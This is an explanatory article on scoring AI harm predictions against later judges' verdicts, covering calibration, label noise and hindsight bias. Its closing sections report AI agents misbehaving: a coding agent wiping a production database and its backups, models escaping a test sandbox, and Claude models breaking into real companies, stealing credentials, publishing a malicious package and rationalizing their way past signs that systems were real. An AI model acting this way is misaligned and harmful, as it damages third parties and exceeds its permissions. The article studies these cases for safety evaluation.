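# Retroactive relabeling of AI trajectories by later evaluators, and hindsight bias

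## What retroactive relabeling is and why it is used

Retroactive relabeling is a way to check predictions about what AI systems will do. A developer keeps the record of a system's run and later asks a more capable model, or a person who knows what followed, whether the system's action caused harm. The developer then uses the answer as the label for scoring a prediction made before the action ran. Developers have reason to wait because harm is often hidden or open to dispute when someone must decide whether to allow an action.

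In an invented example, a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can issue commands on a computer) to free space on a database server. The agent finds a table that no program has read for eighteen months and proposes a command that deletes its rows. A second model reads the proposal and estimates a 3% chance that the command will cause harm within two years. The company blocks only commands rated above 5%, so the command runs. It frees the space, and nobody complains. A year later, a stronger model reads the log of the run alongside the company's later correspondence. The table turns out to have held the only copies of some consent forms that a regulator has since requested, so the stronger model labels the action harmful.

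That story has six stages: record, predict, freeze, wait, judge and score. The company records the run as a trajectory, which holds the instructions, the messages, the agent's commands, the observations that came back and, where the developer keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. The second model is the evaluator under test, and its 3% is an ex ante harm prediction, meaning a probability stated before anyone knows the outcome. The company then freezes the prediction by storing it with its date, the evaluator's version and the exact question, because a forecast that someone can change afterwards doesn't test the evaluator. The question needs a time limit and a description of what counts as harm, so that the prediction and the later label concern the same event. After the wait, the later judge (the stronger model) reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. The last step compares the frozen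 3% with that verdict, which may be wrong and may then distort the score.

What the company stores limits what any judge can find. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared model judges on agent runs in two test environments. A judge that read only the trajectory found 53% of the confirmed harms. Combining its verdicts with those of a judge that inspected the state of the environment raised the share to 94%. If an agent deletes a database table, for example, the loss is visible in the database, but the log may contain only a success message.

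Hindsight relabeling is a different technique with a similar name, used in reinforcement learning. It changes the goal of a failed run to match what the run achieved, which turns the failure into training data. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) traces the technique to Hindsight Experience Replay, and *AgentHER* (2026) applies it to language-model agents by rewriting their prompts.

### Evaluators that output a probability of harm

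Some safety filters only pass or block a proposed action, while others give it a number that a later verdict can test. *CORA* (2026) describes an evaluator of the second kind for agents that operate phone apps. It gives every proposed action a risk score, and the agent may carry out the action on its own only if the score is at or below a threshold.

A more ambitious version comes from LawZero, a research organization in Montreal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design called Scientist AI. At its center is the Predictor, a model whose only job is to estimate how probable a statement is, given the data. Ordinary code around it, the Scaffold, uses those estimates to decide what the system releases. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold obtains two further probabilities from the Predictor: the chance of a harmful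 event *H* if the system releases the answer, and the chance of *H* if the system abstains. It converts both to log-odds and subtracts:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{abstain}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold abstains.

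The same arithmetic applies to the database command, with "run" in place of "release". Suppose the chance of harm is 3% if the command runs and 0.5% if it does not, because a full disk also carries some risk. The log-odds are about −3.48 and −5.29. The excess is 1.82, so running the command multiplies the odds of harm by about six. A threshold of 1 would block the command, and a threshold of 2 would allow it. Bengio and colleagues note that the comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that an agent needs a cautious default action.

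Log-odds measure relative change, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as a rise from 1% to about 9%. The guardrail therefore depends on very small probabilities being right, and these take the longest to check against events. The design's mathematical safety bound doesn't guarantee that they are right, because it holds relative to the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate that the Predictor's data and prior support, and the posterior can be wrong about the world. Only a comparison with events can show whether harm occurs in 3% of the cases given a 3% probability.

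Scientist AI is also still largely a specification. The 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the Predictor's data but no finished algorithm for doing so, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a guardrail tool that attaches to existing models. The specification also restricts how developers could use later verdicts. Training must not favor one Predictor over another because of what its deployed outputs caused, although later observations may join the dataset as ordinary records. Developers could therefore include a verdict as evidence about what happened, but could not use it to reward a Predictor for having avoided harm.

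### Why these predictions are hard to check

An evaluator may not find out how an AI's action turned out for years, if ever, whereas weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained.

When harm is rare, outcomes are a weak test of an evaluator's risk estimates. If each of a thousand independent actions has a true 0.1% chance of causing harm, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. An evaluator that had answered zero every time would then look just as good as one that had answered 0.1%. Delay makes this worse, since an action that has caused no visible harm so far may still lead to some later, such as a letter from a regulator.

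People also disagree about what counts as harm. In the Scientist AI design, *H* is whatever event the designers specify, and Bengio and colleagues call this a normative choice that humans should make. Even fairly mechanical labeling needs a rule for what counts as harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) labels agent runs by comparing snapshots of the system before and after the agent's actions, but it still needed a rule that buying the wrong product is harm and changing the product in a shopping cart is not.

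Sometimes the data contain no observations of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper in the same line of research, treats harm as a yes-or-no event and derives upper bounds on its probability, which a guardrail could use to reject actions. The framework includes the case where nobody observes whether harm occurred and something else, such as a language model, has to specify what counts as harm, perhaps unreliably. It also covers an agent that tampers with the guardrail by steering toward states where harm has occurred but the system records none.

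If the company had refused the deletion, the forms would have survived and nobody could have observed whether the refusal was necessary. *CORA*'s loss function counts a blocked action as zero whether or not it was dangerous. This matters for a guardrail built on upper bounds, which can be too cautious. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open problem how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

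Later review mainly helps when harm takes time to appear, or when a better evaluator can judge the same record more accurately than the first one did. It doesn't make rare harm more common, and an action that never ran has no outcome to check.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An evaluator is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. For example, of all the actions it gives a 3% chance of being harmful, about 3% turn out harmful. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so the outcome of a single action can't show whether an evaluator is well calibrated.

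A model can rank outcomes well and still be poorly calibrated. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) replayed stored moments from agent runs to a decision model and scored its answers against the known results. The model judged whether a task was finished rather than whether harm would follow, but the procedure is the same. It ranked runs that passed above runs that failed fairly well (0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, its estimated probability that the work was done averaged 0.50, while 87% of the runs passed, so relying on its estimates would have meant rechecking a lot of finished work.

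The Brier score puts a single figure on such errors. Code harm as 1 and no harm as 0, subtract the outcome from the predicted probability, square the difference, and average over all predictions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Three predictions are enough to see it work.

| Predicted chance of harm | What happened | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | no harm | 0.0009 |
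| 20% | no harm | 0.0400 |
| 60% | harm | 0.1600 |

The average squared error is 0.067. If the first row is the database command and the stronger model's verdict changes its outcome to harm, the squared error in that row rises to 0.9409 and the average rises to 0.380. That is worse than the 0.25 an evaluator would get by answering 50% every time.

One harmful result does not show that the 3% estimate was wrong. Among a hundred independent actions that each have a 3% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful result is 95%. The single harm is still some evidence. If a rival evaluator had given the command a 30% chance of harm, the result would favor the rival by ten to one, though good prior reasons to trust the first evaluator could outweigh that. Repeated harm would be stronger evidence against the 3% estimate, because if it were right, ten harmful results in a hundred such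 actions would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning an evaluator gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually believes. If the true chance of harm is *q* and the evaluator states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The evaluator can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If harm is rare, with a true chance of 3%, an evaluator that always answers zero scores on average only 0.0009 worse per prediction than one that answers 3%, and noise will hide that difference in any small sample.

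*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the standard decomposition of the score as calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution measures how well the evaluator separates cases with different rates of harm, and uncertainty depends only on how often harm occurs. An evaluator that gives every action the average rate of harm is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its user decide which command to stop, so it is useful to measure calibration and resolution separately.

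Some evaluators rarely give probabilities between zero and one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured two models that screen content for harm. One gave scores with a calibration error of 4.3%. The other, which reasons in writing before it answers, put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When such a score is wrong, it receives the maximum Brier penalty of 1.

### Outcome labels and decision labels

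"Was the deletion harmful?" can be a question about the outcome or about the decision. The outcome label records whether harm occurred, and the decision label records whether the action was unacceptably risky given what the agent could have known at the time. That includes information the agent didn't have but could have obtained. If it could have learned from one query that the table held the only copies, skipping that query made its decision worse than it appears from the log.

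The two labels can differ in either direction. An agent may carelessly delete a table that nobody needs, or act carefully and still destroy something whose value no one could have guessed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that an answer key made of outcomes is the wrong measure of how good decisions were, because outcomes depend on how uncertainty happened to resolve.

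An outcome can be obvious even when it is unclear how to label the decision that led to it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a maker of rental-management software, in nine seconds, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's founder put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision-making, because the hosting provider's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation. The outcome could be labeled without later review, but to label the decision, a judge would have to establish what the agent could have found out about those backups before it made the call.

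Outcome labels and decision labels test different parts of a guardrail. A probability of harm is a forecast, so the developer should score it against outcome labels. The choice to allow or block an action also depends on the action's purpose, so it should be scored against decision labels. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man with disabling chest pain whose physician performs a bypass operation. The operation kills 8% of patients, relieves the pain and adds five years of life expectancy. Operating may well be a sound decision despite the 8% risk, while taking a 3% risk of destroying irreplaceable records to save some disk space may not be.

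Knowing what happened is indispensable for the outcome label and can corrupt the decision label, by two routes.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it occurred. Fischhoff found the effect in people who were largely unaware of it (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper).

Outcome bias is the tendency to give a result more weight in judging a decision than it deserves as evidence about that decision. It can occur even when the judge knows the exact odds the decision maker faced.

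In the database case, a judge with hindsight bias reads about the regulator's letter and decides that anyone should have put the risk at 40%, while a judge with outcome bias accepts the 3% estimate but still condemns the command because the forms are gone.

Using the outcome to judge a decision can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, since it may suggest that the decision maker had seen warning signs. This justification is weaker when the judge has the full trajectory, which shows most of what the agent could see. A judge can also learn from outcomes how often deletion commands go wrong. That is a reason to raise the estimated risk of future deletions, but it does not show that an earlier one was reckless.

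In practice, the two labels are easy to confuse. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) uses a model judge to score each day of simulated conversations with an AI companion from 0 to 4. If the judge later links an earlier day to a high-risk trajectory, that day loses one point. The deduction makes sense as a note that the day's replies may have contributed to later problems, but it is doubtful as a grade for the replies themselves, because the same replies would have kept the point if the simulation had ended well.

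## Scoring an old prediction against a later verdict

If a developer computes the Brier score of frozen predictions by treating later verdicts as the truth, the judge's mistakes don't average out over thousands of trajectories, even if the judge is right about 95% of actions. Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the judge has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a harm. Collecting more verdicts does not shrink the resulting error.

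### How a judge's mistakes change the apparent rate of harm

Let *Y* be the truth about an action, 1 if it caused harm and 0 if it did not, and let *Z* be the judge's verdict, coded the same way. The false-alarm rate *a* is the share of harmless actions that the judge labels harmful. The miss rate *b* is the share of harmful actions that the judge labels harmless. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the same two error rates to describe a noisy stand-in for the truth.

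Now take all the actions to which the evaluator under test gave some probability *p*. A fraction P(*Y* = 1 | *p*) of them really caused harm, and the judge flags 1 − *b* of those. It also flags a share *a* of the rest. Adding the two gives the rate at which these actions receive a verdict of harm:

$$P(Z=1 \mid p) = (1-b)\,P(Y=1 \mid p) + a\,[1 - P(Y=1 \mid p)] = a + (1-a-b)\,P(Y=1 \mid p).$$

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same whatever the evaluator predicted.

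Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and misses 20% of harmful ones. A perfectly calibrated evaluator then gets these results.

| Prediction, equal to the true rate of harm | Rate of harm verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.08% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 3% | 7.25% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% |

This evaluator's predictions are exactly right in every row, but a developer who treated the verdicts as the truth would conclude that its 1% predictions were almost six times too low and its 90% predictions much too high. The columns agree only at 20%, where false alarms and misses cancel. For other error rates, they agree at *a*/(*a* + *b*).

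The factor 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75, determines how much the rate of harmful verdicts changes with the real risk. Liu and Chen prove that when *a* and *b* add up to 1, the stand-in is independent of the truth. For example, a judge that labels 30% of all actions harmful at random has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7. It would label 30% of actions harmful at every level of predicted risk, however good the evaluator.

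The distortion matters most when harm is rare. Out of 10,000 actions that each carry a 1% risk, about 100 cause harm, and the judge catches 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless actions, so 86% of its 575 verdicts of harm are wrong, even though it judges 95% of all actions correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a judge that never found any harm would be correct 99% of the time. Catching every harmful action would not help, because it would raise the rate of harm verdicts slightly, from 5.75% to 5.95%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still missing a fifth of the harm would lower the verdict rate to 0.9%, close to the true 1%. When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate therefore has to be well below the rate of harm.

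### Why the Brier score favors predicting the judge

The Brier score rewards an evaluator for stating the true chance of the event the developer scores, which here is a verdict of harm. If an action has a true chance *q* of causing harm, the judge will label it harmful with probability *r* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*q*. *r* replaces *q* in the earlier formula for the expected score, so the evaluator gets the best expected score by stating the chance of a harmful verdict, *r*, rather than the chance of harm, *q*. For an action with a true risk of 1%, the best answer is 5.75%.

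A developer who tries several versions of an evaluator and keeps the one with the lowest score will tend to keep a version whose predictions resemble the judge's verdicts, even if the evaluator has no information about the judge. Training an evaluator on the verdicts also pushes its predictions toward them.

The effect can rank a useless evaluator above a perfect one. Suppose half of an agent's commands carry a 0.1% risk of harm and the other half carry 3%. Evaluator A gives the exact risk of each command, while Evaluator B answers 6% every time. With the same judge as before, their expected Brier scores are as follows.

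| Evaluator | Scored against actual harm | Scored against verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.1% or 3%, always correct) | 0.0150 | 0.0598 |
| B (always 6%) | 0.0172 | 0.0578 |

Lower scores are better, so A scores better on actual harm and B scores better on the verdicts, although B can't help anyone decide which command to stop. The developer might pick A by luck with a small sample, but would almost certainly pick B with a very large one.

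The effect on safety depends on the guardrail. The company in the database example blocks commands rated above 5%. An evaluator that had learned to predict this judge would rate every command with any risk at all above 5%, so the company's agent could do almost nothing. A guardrail of the Scientist AI type, which compares the log-odds of harm with and without the action, would instead become too permissive. In the database example, the chance of harm was 3% with the command and 0.5% without it, a log-odds difference of 1.82. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both situations, the chances of a harm verdict are 7.25% and about 5.4%, and the difference falls to 0.32. A threshold of 1, which would have blocked the command, now allows it.

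All of this bias has a known form, so a developer who knew *a* and *b* could undo it with some algebra, but developers seldom know them.

### When the better evaluator still comes out ahead

A fallible judge can still rank many evaluators correctly. When two evaluators rate actions that all have the same true risk, their order reverses only if the midpoint between their predictions lies between the true risk and the verdict rate. If the true risk is 1% and the verdict rate is 5.75%, an evaluator that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 1%, because the midpoint is 3%. An evaluator that predicts 30% still scores worse than the one that predicts 1%, because the midpoint is 15.5%. This judge's verdicts can therefore expose an evaluator that grossly exaggerates small risks, but they can't show that 1% was a better prediction than 5%, and a guardrail against rare harm depends on distinctions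 of that size.

A developer can also check only whether the evaluator scores harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues describe AUC as immune to this sort of label error in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They say the same of the balanced error, which averages the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of an evaluator that only passes or blocks. If one evaluator has a higher AUC than another against the truth, it also has a higher expected AUC against the verdicts, even when nobody knows *a* and *b*, so A would beat B in the last example.

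But the gap between evaluators is much smaller when harm is rare. With harm in 1% of actions and the same judge, an evaluator with a true AUC of 0.90 would score about 0.555 against the verdicts, and one with 0.80 would score about 0.541. The better evaluator still scores higher, but the developer needs many verdicts to detect the difference. AUC also ignores calibration. An evaluator could multiply all its probabilities by ten and keep the same AUC, as long as none had to be capped at 100%, so the developer can't use AUC to decide where to set a threshold.

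Another way to protect the ranking is to have the later judge give a probability instead of a yes or no. About 14% of the 575 actions that the judge flagged above had caused harm, as had about 0.2% of the 9,425 that it cleared. If the judge had reported those percentages as its verdicts, they would have averaged 1% across all 10,000 actions, and a calibrated evaluator would have looked calibrated. The better evaluator would also have kept its lead under squared error, because the spread in the judge's figures adds the same amount to every evaluator's expected score.

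*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) develops this kind of scoring for forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet. On data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, its version of the quadratic rule was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the idea to language models. It scores each model's forecast against an aggregate of other models' forecasts, moved closer to 0 or 1, and reports a strong correlation with scores based on real outcomes. However, the stand-in has to be right on average. If a judge assigns 90% whenever it suspects harm, when the correct figure is 14%, most of the distortion returns.

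None of these protections is reliable if the judge's error rates vary with the kind of action. If a judge wrongly flags 15% of harmless deletions but 1% of other harmless commands, an evaluator that rates deletions as riskier will do better on both the Brier score and the AUC, even if deletions are no more dangerous than other commands. An evaluator that misses the same harmful actions as its judge will also score better.

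### An experiment in predicting a researcher's judgments

Forecasters have sometimes deliberately predicted an evaluator's judgment instead of the answer to the underlying question. In 2019, a group using the prediction platform Foretold asked whether a crowd could predict a trusted researcher's conclusions before she did the research. Many important questions are too vague to settle by pointing to an event. For these, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes choosing one or more trusted evaluators to decide the answer and having people forecast their judgments.

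The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, known for blog posts that test a book's reliability by checking a few of its claims. According to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, she took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe, and added an overall claim about the book's reliability. One of the ten was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favorable to industrialization than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, usually as a distribution over the claim's accuracy. The forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research on each.

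Van Nostrand had six hours, and she drew eight of the ten claims at random to investigate. Because forecasters did not know which claims she would draw, they had reason to work on all of them. The organizers point out that they could use this method to collect forecasts on a hundred claims and still have a judge check only ten. A developer with a large archive of trajectories could do the same by freezing a prediction for each one and sending a random sample to an expensive judge.

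The organizers wanted her to benefit from the forecasters' research without seeing their conclusions, so they gave her an edited set of comments that kept the sources and facts but left out probabilities and opinions. She saw everything only after settling on an answer, and she changed none of her answers. To check her consistency, she spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organizers judged her highly consistent.

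The averaged prediction of nineteen forecasters recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms earned a log score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for giving 70% to an event that then happens (a perfect score is 0). Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving 5% to an event that then happens, and a second group, made up of paid online crowdworkers, did about as badly. Including the value of everyone's time, the nineteen forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Per unit of resources, they provided 72% or 73% as much information as she did, which implies that they provided nearly nine-tenths as much information in total as her own research.

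This is encouraging evidence that people can predict a careful judge's evaluations, though it comes from eight claims and one judge. The organizers called the project an exploration, not an experiment, and added the crowdworkers only after the first results were in. In two earlier, smaller trial runs, the crowd predicted her evaluations poorly.

It is much weaker evidence that the forecasters predicted the truth. To calculate the value of the forecasts, the organizers assumed Van Nostrand was unbiased and took the mean of her final distribution as the correct answer. In the notation above, they measured agreement with *Z* and assumed *Z* stood for *Y*. Her consistency doesn't show that she was unbiased, since a judge can repeat the same mistake a week later.

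The organizers warn against reading too much into the crowdworkers' poor scores, partly because the crowdworkers did not know that Van Nostrand would decide the answers and so "had less information to model the person" whose judgments counted. The crowdworkers also put in less effort and did not use the more flexible kinds of distribution, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from not knowing who the judge was. Still, her identity would have been irrelevant if the task had been simply to find out about British legal history.

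A reader's comment under the first post raised the incentive problem. Under the scheme, a forecaster who thinks the judge is systematically biased gets no reward for saying so, and is rewarded more for working out the bias and matching it.

The organizers partly addressed this by asking each forecaster for two numbers, a prediction of the judge's answer and a personal belief about the truth. Someone who predicts the judge accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. An evaluator of AI actions could likewise report a 1% chance of harm and a 5.75% chance of a harm verdict. The developer could score the second number and use a large gap between the two to flag a trajectory for closer review. But the first number, which the guardrail requires, would still go unscored.

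The organizers also worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' evidence, though with their opinions removed. If the forecasters had all found the same misleading source, it could have biased their forecast and her answer in the same direction. A later judge that reads the evaluator's explanation along with the trajectory could be misled in a similar way. A simple precaution is to hide both the frozen prediction and the reasons for it from the judge.

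### Language models as resolvers

Forecasters have to know a human judge's habits to predict their verdict, and it takes long familiarity with someone's work to trust them as a judge. One proposal from the forecasting community is to name a specific language-model system as the judge in the question. "Will people generally consider this project a failure in 2026?" becomes "Will this system, averaged over 20 runs, consider the project a failure in 2026?" Forecasters could test the system's verdicts on invented accounts of the future, so its eventual answer should rarely surprise them.

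Repeated runs remove only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge flags each harmless action in a random 5% of its runs, a majority vote over 20 runs will almost never flag one. If it flags the same 5% of harmless actions every time, the vote changes nothing, and forecasters who can practice with the judge will learn which actions those are. Naming the judge in advance also rules out using a more capable one that may exist by the time of the verdict, which is one of the main reasons for waiting.

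The largest recent test of language models in this role comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write questions about future events in the autumn of 2025 and had other agents look up the answers in January 2026. The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. It kept only questions that further agents gave the top rating for quality, for lack of ambiguity and for the likelihood that an agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

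Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cast a further vote. To estimate accuracy, FutureSearch had an expert forecaster carefully resolve 100 of the questions, drawn at random. The system had made four errors: a wrong "yes", a wrong "no", and two answers to questions it should have annulled because the required data did not exist. Assuming at the start that every error rate was equally likely, Bosse and colleagues estimated the true error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The headline accuracy of about 95% could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, and this estimate assumes that one expert's answers were correct.

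An error rate of that size matters little for this use, because about 29% of the questions resolved "yes", and at that frequency wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers roughly cancel out. More capable models also got better Brier scores (0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro), as one would expect if the answers were mostly right. Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver, however, so shared errors may have slightly improved its score. The same resolver would be much less suitable for rare harms. It gave one wrong "yes" among roughly 70 questions whose answer was "no", which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, though one case is too few for a firm estimate. If an event had a true chance of 0.1%, that rate would produce about 15 times as many "yes" answers as there were real events.

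The questions were also much easier to settle than whether an action caused harm. One was whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025, and another was whether the Food and Drug Administration would approve a certain eye drug by the end of the year. An official body publishes the answer, other sites repeat it, and the question specifies the threshold and the date. Even so, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question. Whether deleting some consent forms harmed anyone may depend on private correspondence, and two people who have read all of it may still disagree.

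A judge of harm would also face questions much like the ones the resolver handled worst. Bosse and colleagues found that the resolver had the most trouble with questions that required searching a database, or confirming that something had not happened when few people would have reported it. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because a lack of search results about such an addition did not mean it hadn't happened. Most AI actions cause no visible harm, so a later judge constantly has to confirm that harm did not happen, often in cases that no newspaper would cover.

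Sometimes a question should be annulled because the available evidence cannot settle it. Opus 4.5 made all five annulments, and the three Gemini agents alone would have made none. On a question about whether a list of grants had appeared on a government page within certain dates, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the page's "last updated" note. Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the period. A later judge of harm also needs the option of returning no verdict, because a forced yes or no on a trajectory with missing evidence counts as much in the Brier score as a well-supported one.

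## What a later review finds, and which trajectories it reaches

A later judge can improve on an early prediction if it is more capable than the evaluator under test, has more time and better tools, or knows facts that were unavailable when the evaluator made its prediction. In the database example, a more capable model might notice that a message early in the log mentions the consent forms. A judge with more time could search the backups for other copies of them. Neither would need the regulator's letter, which didn't exist when the agent ran the command.

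These advantages call for different responses to a bad score. If a stronger model would have rated the command at 30% from the same log, the company could have used that model originally. It could also have searched the backups before the command ran. But the letter shows how the uncertainty resolved, and even a better evaluator could not have read it before the command ran.

### Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests

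On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software vulnerability. The models had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar events, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

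The search began on July 23 and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. They involved six runs, about one in 23,500, and four of the six hit the same organization. The earliest dated from April, and no one at Anthropic had noticed it for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

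All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic stated in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online.

Live internet access changes the outcome label even when the commands in the log are the same. The exercise is to exploit a weak password on a fictional company's server, but doing the same to a real company's server is an intrusion. An evaluator that read one of these runs and accepted the prompt's description would have put the chance of real harm near zero.

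Unlike the regulator's letter, this fact was available all along. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's disclosure in July gave the company a specific question to ask of each run. By then, a review could label an intrusion but was three months too late to prevent it. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Charlie Eriksen, who welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring.

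### Judging the harm and judging the conduct

All three incidents caused real harm, whatever the models believed. A judge labeling the models' decisions also has to ask what each model could have known. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation and they had treated what they found as part of it, which was arguably reasonable.

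*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published six weeks later, on September 9, withdrew the July assessment's claims about what the models believed, because the only evidence for them was what the models had said they believed. It instead describes two faults: biased reasoning, where a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

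| Model | What it did to real systems | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company that resembled the fictional target, and deleted a user account | Recognized a real system and continued | Reckless, because it assumed it had permission and almost never checked |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Suspected that the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | The most worrying case, with biased reasoning and recklessness |
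| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems after its assigned target shut down | Stopped once it recognized that the target was real | Showed some concern about real effects, but may have stopped by luck |

The new assessment came mostly from studying the same runs for longer and with better tools. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79% of the outputs signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5's written reasoning clearly treated the output that way at only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer the question while the original model could ignore it, as it did about a quarter of the time. Still, the copies were no more capable than the original and had no new facts, but they also had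 no long record of earlier actions to justify.

Anthropic also replayed the transcripts with edited evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the network might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

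Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded mainly to being denied permission. A record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against the target, at 67% rather than 69%. A banner on the company's system denying permission reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. In July, Anthropic had identified Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real. The replays suggest that the model was mistaken about what it was permitted to do and would have respected a clear refusal.

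The internal research model had received credit in July for stopping. When Anthropic replayed its run from the moment it recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later in the other replays, but a single trajectory is only one sample of what a model might do, and a reckless model can look careful by chance. Replaying a decision many times is therefore a better way to label it than reading the original run once, though the edited replays can't reproduce the original environment perfectly.

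The reported harm changed as well, so even an outcome label may need a second review. In July, Anthropic reported that the package had run on 15 real systems. By September it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. The July report on the Opus 4.7 incident, however, included the stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deleted account.

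### The incident that the July review missed

The September post also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually entered an outside party's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information.

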